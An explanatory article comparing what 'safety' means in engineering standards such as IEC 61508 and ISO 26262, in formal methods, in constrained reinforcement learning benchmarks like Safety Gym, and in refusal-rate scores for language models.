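# How the word safety is used in machine learning papers and in engineering standards

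## What safety means in engineering standards

Safety engineers work out how a machine, plant or vehicle could hurt people, and reduce that danger to a level society will accept. They follow standards, which are published documents that set an industry's terms, methods and targets. In machine learning, a program, usually called a model, gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. People in both fields write about safety, assurance and guarantees, but they often mean different things by these words. Both fields now use them about the same products, because machine learning models steer cars and analyse medical scans.

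A machine learning reviewer who read "our model is safe" in a conference paper would most likely take it to mean that the model misbehaved less often than earlier models when tested on some set of harmful requests or risky situations. A certification engineer, whose job is to check products against a standard, would not know what the claim meant until she knew what machine the model was in, who would be near it, and how often it would fail. She would expect a list of the ways it could injure someone, an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is, and a reason for thinking that the remaining risk is acceptable. A test score might be part of the evidence, but it could not replace the rest.

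Part of the difference comes from the kind of document each reader is used to. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. Their committees draft a text and the national bodies vote on it. A guide such as ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, needs approval from at least three quarters of the bodies that vote. Standards mix normative clauses, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet, with informative clauses, which only give guidance. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts take even the informative clauses as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done. Manufacturers also pay independent firms to certify their products. A conference paper involves no such voting or certification. A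 few authors report a result, a few reviewers decide whether it is new and sound, and nobody has to follow it. A loose definition in a paper causes its readers some confusion, but one in a standard can end up in a contract or a lawsuit.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

ISO and IEC publish Guide 51 for the committees that write other standards, so its definitions appear in many standards. The definitions build on one another. Harm covers injuries to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Tolerable risk is the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

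A product can meet that definition and still occasionally kill someone, as long as it does so no more often than society tolerates. Commercial jets are the usual example of success. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives their fatality risk for 2022 as 0.11 per million flights, which is equivalent to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The study also stresses that the tolerable level of risk varies. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would, and an air force will fly an aircraft at a level of risk that a commercial operator could not accept. Engineers therefore cannot calculate whether a risk is tolerable, although they can estimate the risk itself. In Guide 51, "acceptable risk" means the same thing as "tolerable risk".

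"Hazard" has two common uses. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a washing machine. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs. The chapter *Safety*, in a textbook on building products with machine learning, uses "hazard" for the system condition that makes an accident possible, which in the washing machine example is the drum turning with the door open. This second usage is more useful for design because a designer can seldom remove the drum but can usually prevent it from turning while the door is open.

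Guide 51 advises against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives because people tend to hear them as "an assurance of freedom from risk". It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". By that advice, a machine learning paper should replace "our model is safe" with a statement of what the model protects against.

Guide 51 also covers misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) describes the usual division, in which unintended harm is a safety accident and maliciously caused harm is a security event. Under this division, tricking a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon would be largely a security matter, though machine learning researchers would call it a safety problem.

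The main standards for electronics and vehicles build on the same chain with small changes of wording, and the small changes matter.

| Standard | What it covers | Safety is | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Any product, process, service or system | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | People, property, environment |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | Mainly people and the environment |
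| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electronic systems in road vehicles | "absence of unreasonable risk" | People |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicle functions that work as designed but not well enough | As in ISO 26262 | People |

Many industry standards, including those for chemical plants, railways and cars, are based on IEC 61508. It covers functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronic and software functions working correctly. Lundteigen finds the official definition unclear about borderline cases and teaches her own, which begins "The safety achieved by active safety systems in response to hazardous situations". Her definition covers a sprinkler controller but not a fireproof wall. According to a note under "safety" in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning can change completely in combinations such as "functional safety".

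*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the automotive definitions in full. In ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context" according to "valid societal moral concepts". Harm is "physical injury or damage of persons", which excludes property damage. Hazard has the narrowest definition, a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior". A malfunction is a failure, or behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. If a car does exactly what its designers intended and still hits someone, these definitions do not cover the accident.

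Cars that depend on cameras and learned software can have that kind of accident. Ladkin describes how an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the five seconds before the collision. Whether that was a malfunction depends on how one reads the design intent, but nothing had broken in the way a brake line breaks. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Its central term, the safety of the intended functionality, keeps the test of unreasonable risk but applies it to "hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies", either in what the function is meant to do or in how engineers have built it. An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, where nobody thought of the situation, or a limit of the technology, such as a radar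 pulse that produces no return.

ISO 21448 also includes the concept of an operational design domain, the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". For a driver-assistance feature, these might be divided highways, daylight and no snow. A safety claim for the feature applies only under those conditions. Few machine learning papers state their conditions this precisely, so readers usually have to infer them from the test data.

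### From a hazard to an integrity level

The definitions become practical through a calculation. Consider a vessel in a chemical plant that holds flammable gas under pressure; the figures are invented, but the method is ordinary. The hazard is pressure above what the vessel can hold. If the vessel bursts, the explosion will probably kill anyone standing beside it, which settles the severity. The plant's normal controls let the pressure get out of hand about once every two years. A worker is near the vessel a tenth of the time, which is the exposure. Without protection, the plant can expect fatal accidents at a rate of

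0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year,

or one in twenty years. Suppose that the company and its regulator will tolerate one in 4,000 years, a rate of 0.00025. Protection then has to cut the risk by a factor of 0.05 / 0.00025 = 200.

Engineers turn the factor into a safety requirement. When the pressure passes a stated limit, the safety system must close the inlet valve within a stated time, and on average it may fail to do so no more than once in 200 occasions. The permitted probability of failure on demand is therefore 1/200, or 0.005. Engineers then look up this number in IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of target failure rates. Lundteigen reproduces these bands. The right-hand column of the table converts the hourly rates into years.

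| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly rate as one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

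Low demand means that the function has to act less than once a year on average, like the valve in the example, which falls in SIL 2. High demand means once a year or more. In continuous mode the function runs as part of normal operation, with no separate demands to count failures against, so engineers count failures per hour. Lundteigen writes that some industries refuse to plan for SIL 4 because they think it is unrealistic to build and maintain, while railway signalling depends on it.

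If the company moves a control desk next to the vessel, so that somebody is always there, exposure rises from 0.1 to 1. The required risk reduction factor becomes 2,000, the permitted probability of failure becomes 0.0005, and the requirement becomes SIL 3. The same valve design, which was adequate before the move, is no longer adequate.

Carmakers use a similar method with their own scale, set out in ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure, and controllability, which is how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. They use the three ratings to assign an automotive safety integrity level, from A up to D. Koopman and Widen remark that controllability is awkward to rate in a car with no driver.

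A number such as 0.005 describes random failures much better than systematic ones. Random failures, such as a valve sticking or a sensor drifting, happen because parts wear. Nobody can say when a particular valve will stick, but maintenance records show how often valves of that type do. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Every copy of the product has the same mistake, so adding a second identical controller gives no protection against it. Software does not wear out, and all its failures are systematic.

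A safety integrity level (SIL) is more than a failure rate. Lundteigen explains that the probability figures leave out some kinds of failure and rely on uncertain data, and that the level also determines how much care developers must take. For example, IEC 61508 strongly recommends automated checking of the error-prone parts of the programming language from SIL 3 upwards. A supplier's claim that software meets SIL 3 is therefore largely about how people specified, wrote and checked it.

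Trained models do not fit this scheme well. Every copy of a neural network has the same learned parameters, so its errors are systematic. Researchers nevertheless report them as a rate, the share of test cases the network got wrong, which looks like the failure probability of a valve. The rate can serve as a failure probability only to the extent that the test cases resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

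### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers attribute safety to a system in its setting rather than to a component, partly because the setting can change the requirement while the equipment stays the same, as the control desk did in the example. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that a system made of reliable parts is not necessarily safe. The chapter *Safety* borrows her illustration of a gas tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure inside may be much higher and the explosion worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve is safer, even though it is less reliable. Accidents also happen when every part works to its specification, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw.

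The chapter states that "Software by itself cannot be unsafe" and applies the same point to machine learning models. A model causes harm only through something else, such as a car that accelerates or a doctor who acts on a wrong recommendation. On this view, much of what is called safety research is about reliability, including work on accuracy and on robustness, the tendency of a model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. Improving either makes errors rarer but doesn't affect what happens after an error, which an engineer wants to know first. A product can be safe even if its model has a mediocre error rate, as long as something else catches the model's mistakes.

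Engineers count the person using a chatbot as part of the system, because the same answer about drug doses can be harmless to a pharmacist and dangerous to a teenager. They therefore call the model itself "neither safe nor unsafe", which may sound evasive when there is so little machinery between the model and the person. Habli's definition of AI safety reflects the engineers' view by referring to use: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first edition of Guide 51 has the same definition without the 
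words "caused by the use of AI". Habli concedes that this approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Their developers often avoid naming a purpose, and the companies that adopt a model for a definite purpose seldom have the access they need to judge how likely it is to go wrong. The definition still applies to these models, but nobody is well placed to carry out the assessment it requires.

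### Disputes among engineers

Driverless cars have also led engineers to argue over their own definitions of safety. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that "absence of unreasonable risk" is too weak a test for a vehicle without a driver. In practice, they write, the industry lists hazards, reduces the risk from each to an acceptable level and calls the car safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require manufacturers to add up the remaining risks or consider who bears them.

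The evidence comes largely from robotaxis in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 cases of the cars interfering with emergency crews. Often a car had stopped because its software could not handle a situation. Stopping was the cautious way to avoid a crash, but it left the car in the way of a fire engine. Nobody could show definitively that a person came to harm, so there was little to record under a definition of safety that counts injuries from malfunctions. Eleven of the 74 cases happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. In a separate and much worse case, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath.

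According to Koopman and Widen, human drivers handled much that the standards leave out. They deal with surprises, make room for others, obey the law, and notice when conditions have become too bad to go on. The last of these poses the biggest problem for existing definitions, because a safety claim that covers only the operational design domain is worth little if nothing keeps the vehicle inside that domain. A driverless car has to recognise a cloudburst for itself, and machine learning systems have particular trouble recognising conditions that their training did not cover.

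Koopman and Widen also want a definition of safety that accounts for how harm is spread. They imagine an automated fleet that halves road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. For example, if 20 of 100 annual deaths had been pedestrians, there would now be 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. Under the rival test of "positive risk balance", which Waymo and Cruise have both relied on in their public statements, a car is safe enough if it does less harm overall than human drivers do. The fleet would pass that test, though many people would still call the outcome unacceptable.

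"Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles" proposes treating safety as the satisfaction of a set of constraints, with low total risk as one constraint among several. Another might cap the risk to pedestrians. Another might forbid a car to roll through stop signs, even if a study found that doing so reduced rear-end collisions. The paper widens "loss" to include harm to society at large and removes the "given environment" from the definition of a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). It also favors saying that a system "has acceptable safety" over saying that it is "safe".

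A defender of ISO 26262 could answer that its definition already refers to society's moral concepts, so a regulator could find the imaginary fleet unreasonable without new wording. Koopman and Widen anticipate this objection. They argue that companies that want cheap compliance will take the narrowest reading available, and that a standard's wording should state what is intended. Their point about incentives is hard to dispute. Their list of safety problems, though, includes passengers who leave buses for robotaxis, since buses are safer per mile, and including that problem extends "safety" to a fair part of transport policy. A set of constraints is also only as good as the process for deciding whose constraints to include. They present their definitions as the start of a discussion, which seems right.

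Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objects to the conventional idea of safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he calls this idea Safety-I. People who hold it study accidents, so the better they do their job, the fewer accidents they have to learn from. His alternative, Safety-II, is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. After a wrong dose on a hospital ward, for example, Hollnagel would examine the error, as a Safety-I investigator would, but also the thousands of correct doses and the small adjustments nurses made to get them right.

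Leveson answered in 2020 that Safety-I is a caricature, because safety engineers have long worked to design hazards out before anyone is hurt. Hollnagel's idea is also hard to use for certification. The vessel in the earlier example works as intended nearly every day, and we learn little from counting those days about the rare day when the valve has to close. His idea has had more influence in hospitals and air traffic control, where people adapt constantly, than on standards for equipment.

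### Machine learning under the standards

In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a table of software techniques in Part 3 grades "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A developer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. The neighbouring rows list other methods by which a running system copes with its own faults, such as graceful degradation, so the row does not cover a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The matching passage in Part 7 is rather favourable to AI that supports supervisory actions. The standard's reputation for banning AI comes from this one row, which *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) and an engineer's blog post, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, both treat as a verdict on AI in general.

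In practice, the 2010 edition still comes close to banning AI, for other reasons. Lundteigen, writing in July 2026, states flatly that it does not permit AI, and her reasons come from properties that any safety software should have. Developers must show that the software is correct against its specification, but a trained network's specification is only implicit in its training data. They must also show that the software is free of design faults, but nobody can review a network as they would review code. The software's behaviour should be simple and predictable, and a network's is neither. People who cite the famous row as a ban are therefore roughly right about the outcome, although they misread the text. Sovrano and Masetti observe that ISO 26262 has no such entry because it does not mention AI at all. They counted that as permission, but a standard that does not mention AI does not necessarily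 permit it.

The committees' first joint attempt to fill the gap was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It distinguishes three ways of combining AI with safety functions. In the pressure vessel example, a network could decide when to close the valve, it could run the plant while a conventional safety system protects the vessel, or engineers could use it to help design and test a safety system that contains no AI. Existing methods work best for the second arrangement, because the part that must meet the SIL is ordinary software.

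TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers software that engineers can assess with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. For class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, the German commission that looks after occupational safety in standards, says the report contains a lot of information but notes that a deep learning system is hard to evaluate when it is too complex to describe fully.

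Ladkin is more critical, arguing that TR 5469 treats AI as a store of knowledge that an ordinary algorithm consults. His counterexample is a NASA research aircraft, a modified F-15 in which a neural network adjusted the control commands in flight so that the pilot could keep control after damage. No algorithm in that design consults a store of knowledge, and the output is a movement of the control surfaces rather than a prediction. He concludes that the report's advice does not apply to such systems in its current form. His comparison treats prediction as the typical output, though TR 5469 gives it only as an example, and he acknowledges that he did not examine the other examples. He makes a stronger, more general point that statistical testing could in theory replace inspecting the inside of a network, but engineers still dispute whether such evidence is good enough for safety software.

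In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for the car industry. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that contain AI, with guidance on setting safety requirements for a model, managing the data used to train and test it, and building the argument that the result is safe enough. The goal is still "absence of unreasonable risk", so Koopman and Widen's objections apply to this document too.

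A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Its scope will include a clarification on AI. The 2025 draft, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, indicates what this could mean. IEC 61508 applies to class I software in the normal way, and to class II software only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of Part 1 does not cover class III software, though the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL.

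TS 22440 is important because it is meant to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part of TS 22440, lists the same three combinations of AI and safety functions. The third part will contain application examples, and ISO/IEC did not close the comment period on its committee draft until 11 April 2026.

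## Safety in formal methods and in reinforcement learning

Every definition of safety in IEC 61508 and related standards ultimately depends on harm to people or things. Computer scientists in formal methods, who prove mathematically what a program can and cannot do, define safety without mentioning harm. Most researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, call a system safe if its average cost stays below a limit.

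### Something that never happens

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out, and the safety property is that nothing ever goes into a full buffer or comes out of an empty one. This property concerns the program's behaviour, not harm to people. The terms came from Petri nets, diagrams for modelling processes that run side by side, rather than from safety engineering; Lamport writes in a note on the paper that he "stole" them. In a later retrospective, he defined safety more neutrally as a property that "asserts what the program is allowed to do".

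*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P.

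For a controller of the traffic lights where two roads cross, "the two roads never have green at the same time" is a safety property. If both lights turn green at step 57, a recording of the first 57 steps proves the violation, whatever the controller does afterwards. "A driver waiting at red eventually gets green" is a liveness property. No recording, however long, can show a violation, because the light might still change. If we replace "eventually" with "within two minutes", it becomes a safety property, because a recording slightly longer than two minutes can show a violation. The requirement that the valve on the pressure vessel close within a stated time was also of this kind. A proof that the valve would eventually close would not have been enough, because it could still have closed too late to protect people nearby.

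Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, a specification needs both. A controller that keeps both roads at red for ever satisfies the safety property but lets no traffic through.

To prove a safety property, one usually finds a condition that holds at the start and shows that every possible step preserves it. Suppose the controller for the lights starts with one road green and the other red, and its only step is to swap them. Neither the starting state nor any swap gives two greens, so the property holds in every run, which testing could not establish however many runs it covered.

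The controller is still dangerous, because a car that enters the junction at the last moment of green will be crossing when the other road gets its signal. If the junction is 20 metres across, a car at 50 km/h needs about 1.4 seconds to clear it, and a cyclist at 15 km/h needs almost five. The hazard is two vehicles in the junction at once, but the program's states record only the colours of the lights. A designer could add a pause with both roads at red and prove the better property that neither road gets green until the other has been red for five seconds. The proof would still not cover a burnt-out red lamp, because the program's state would be "red" while the driver saw no light.

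None of this is a flaw in the definition. Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point, and they write that good and bad things "are not well-defined concepts". Their own examples of safety properties include first-come-first-served service, so a print queue that lets one job jump ahead commits a safety violation. A proof of a safety property therefore contributes to safety in the standards' sense only if somebody has already worked out how people could get hurt and turned that into the thing that must never happen. Given that work, it is strong evidence against systematic failures. (Proofs about neural networks bring further assumptions.)

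### From "never" to a budget

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Over many runs, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, traces one definition of safety in this field to work from 2008. Under this definition, people label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe one. This requirement is a safety property in Lamport's sense.

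The definition that took over is looser. It uses a constrained Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action;
- a reward r for each step;
- a cost c for each step, which is zero or more;
- a limit d on the total cost.

The agent looks for the policy π that gives the highest expected total reward, subject to

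J_c(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, and T is the last step. Because the condition applies to this average, one bad episode does not show that a policy violates it, whereas one run with two green lights is enough to show that a safety property fails.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains why this version is popular. The total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, so a researcher can combine the two and use existing algorithms. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. A constraint on the average makes the problem much easier to solve than a requirement that something never happen.

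Many papers also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. Discounting is standard for rewards, but it has the odd effect of making an accident count less the later it happens. With γ = 0.99, a collision of cost 1,000 at step 500 adds less than 7 to the total.

### Three strengths of constraint

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort these conditions into three levels by strength. At Level III, the strongest, the system satisfies a hard constraint at every step. At Level II it satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability (a chance constraint). At Level I the designer only encourages the system to satisfy the constraint, for example with a penalty. Brunke and colleagues place the limit on expected total cost at Level I.

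An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the limit d on average cost is 25. Policy A drives a delivery robot that incurs no cost in 98% of episodes and has a collision with a cost of 1,000 in the other 2%. Its average cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so it passes. Policy B never collides but spends 20 steps of every episode in a zone where each step has a cost of 1. Its average cost is also 20, so it passes too.

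| Constraint | Condition | Policy A (rare collisions) | Policy B (constant small costs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average total cost is at most 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Chance constraint | Total cost exceeds 25 in at most 1% of episodes | Fails | Passes |
| Hard limit on the total | Total cost never exceeds 25 | Fails | Passes |
| Hard limit of zero | No step ever has a cost | Fails | Fails |

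Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected-cost condition treats "infrequent severe cost events as equal to frequent mild ones". A chance constraint separates the two policies here only because its limit is 1%. With a limit of 5%, policy A would have passed again.

The probability of staying safe can apply to each step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues write their Level II condition for each step. If a robot stays safe with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes a 1,000-step episode without a violation about once in 23,000 episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, uses a stricter condition, that the robot must stay within a safe set for the whole episode with at least a stated probability.

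A safety engineer would find the figure of 20 familiar, because it combines probability and severity, as risk does in Guide 51. This makes the budget closer to the standards than Lamport's "never" is. But the engineer would question where the 1,000 and the 25 came from. The pressure vessel's target came from the rate of deaths that the company and its regulator would tolerate.

Designers could also set costs from the rate of collisions they will tolerate. If a collision costs 1,000, a policy whose average cost per episode is at most 25 can collide in at most 2.5% of episodes. To keep collisions to one episode in 100,000 under the same limit, the designer would set the collision cost at 2.5 million. Wachi and colleagues give a related result for unsafe states. The probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, so limiting that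 number to 0.01 keeps at least 99% of episodes free of unsafe states. The limit can be stricter than necessary, because it also rejects a policy that enters an unsafe state in only 0.5% of episodes but stays there for ten steps each time, an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode.

### How 25 became the usual limit

Most of the field uses the same limit of 25 as the example. It dates from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding certain objects. These include fragile vases, moving "gremlins", and "hazards", which here are circles on the floor that the robot can roll through.

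Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning. They open their paper by saying that robots which work with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring". In their experiments, every unsafe step has a cost of 1, whatever the robot touched. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and d, the limit on the average cost per episode, is 25, so a robot can do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps and still meet the constraint. The worked example makes this set-up look better than it is, because it gives the collision a cost that reflects its severity. Under Safety Gym's default costs, a one-step collision in 2% of episodes would add only 0.02 to the average.

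Ray and colleagues left the threshold to "the human designer of the system" and listed their own choice, 25, among the hyperparameters, the settings that an experimenter picks by hand. They did not present it as a safe level. Later researchers kept the number. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the "native cost limit" of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

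In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark released in June, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) "call a policy safe when its episodic cost stays below" 25. Their main tests apply this threshold both to a humanoid that must keep to a speed limit and to a spider-like robot that must keep certain legs off the ground. An analysis of harm would be unlikely to produce the same number for both. They average the cost over 128 episodes, so whether a policy counts as safe also depends on the sample. Policy A has about a 7.5% chance of completing 128 episodes without a collision, which would give it a measured cost of zero.

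The usual formulation is still a bound on expected cumulative cost. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted approach, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it too. *SGPC* (2026) defines d as "the safety threshold or the cost limit", as if the two were the same. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more carefully describes a policy that meets the limit as "feasible". The habit of equating safety with a cost limit affects some of the wider AI safety literature, because safe reinforcement learning accounts for a significant portion of the AI safety papers that *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed.

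### The case for the budget

Ray and colleagues defend constraints mainly by comparing them with the obvious alternative, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. A designer cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce which behaviour. If it is too small, the agent learns to accept the danger, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer states the acceptable level directly and can check afterwards whether the agent kept to it. The designer can also reuse a separate cost function in other tasks, because a rule such as "Do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

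Stating the limit separately from the reward lets anyone see the trade-off between them and argue about it, which would be difficult if each team had mixed danger into its reward in its own way. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, an ordinary algorithm with an adjustable penalty weight (PPO-Lagrangian) reduced the excess over the limit to 2.6% of what the same algorithm produced without a constraint, but it kept only 24% of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed for such problems, kept 78% of the reward but still had 59% of the excess. Much like the controller that keeps every light at red, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit on the four-legged robot but earned practically no reward.

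Ray and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost rate over all of training, so that accidents during learning count. An engineer would welcome this for a robot that learns among people, but many later papers assess only the trained policy.

One objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that a designer who can get the reward wrong can also get the cost function wrong, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the costs. One reply is that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, as it can learn rewards. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to find out what the dangers are.

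Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive cost limit for things like battery use or wear. But where any cost means a catastrophe, they argue, there is "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount", so they require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero. This requirement is very close to Lamport's "never". They prove that an idealised form of their method converges to zero cost if the environment is finite and a zero-cost policy exists. For the practical algorithm, they prove only that small steps bring improvement under certain conditions, and their experiments show high but not perfect safety.

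Safety engineers would disagree with both fields about how much failure is acceptable. Even SIL 4 permits some dangerous failures, and no physical machine can meet a requirement of exactly zero. Nobody derived the limit of 25 from a tolerable rate of harm. If an episode lasted an hour, policy A's collision rate would be 2,000 times the upper end of the SIL 1 band.

### From a cost limit to a safety claim

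To support a safety claim in the standards' sense, a developer has to connect the cost to actual harm, derive the limit from a tolerable risk, state the conditions of use, and test the policy where it is most likely to fail. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a simulated delivery vehicle in Safety Gymnasium that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

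The requirements come from an analysis of the hazards. In a HAZOP, a structured review, a team asks how each part of a design could deviate from its intention and what would follow. The HAZOP for this vehicle indicates that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones puts the cargo at substantial risk. A damaged vehicle also endangers the people who have to retrieve it. The three resulting requirements are that the vehicle reaches its goal with energy to spare at least 60% of the time, spends no longer than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone, and collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. These figures are illustrative, and no regulator would accept a 10% collision rate for a real vehicle near people, but each has a stated reason, unlike the usual limit of 25.

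A separate verification team then tests the trained policy with a plan that the developers have not seen. The policy had performed well in the developers' own 1,000 trials, and it does so again in 500 new trials with random layouts. In 250 further trials, the vehicle starts close to the obstacle, reaches the goal only 57.6% of the time and averages 23.5 timesteps in unsafe zones. It misses two of the three requirements, so Imrie and colleagues send the design back to an earlier stage. Few random layouts start the vehicle in that position, so the average over them had hidden the failure.

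If the policy had passed, the team would still have had to test the whole delivery system in realistic scenarios and log its errors. Imrie and colleagues also assume that the simulator models the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which a manufacturer would have to demonstrate.

Even in this careful example, the verification team still uses the mean to check the requirement that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". The mean was 15.5 in the random trials, but many missions could still have spent well over 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone. To check the requirement as written, the team would have needed to report how many missions exceeded 20 timesteps and say how many it would accept.

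## What a safety score for a language model measures

Developers of language models mostly report safety as a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The robots in Safety Gym had a limit to meet, but a refusal rate usually comes without a required minimum, so a reader who learns that a model declined 94% of harmful requests does not know whether that is enough. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), refusals are still the general measure, though some researchers now also give credit for helpfulness, for example when a model explains why it cannot do what the user wants.

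### From prompts to a score

To build a typical benchmark, researchers collect prompts that request dangerous information or illegal advice, and try to cover many topics and writing styles. They send each prompt to the model and record the answer. A judge, often another language model, labels the answer safe or unsafe. Some benchmarks come with their own judge. General-purpose judges, such as Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, also name the type of risk. The researchers then count the labels. If the model declined 470 of 500 prompts, its refusal rate is 94%. Papers on jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals) usually report the attack-success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

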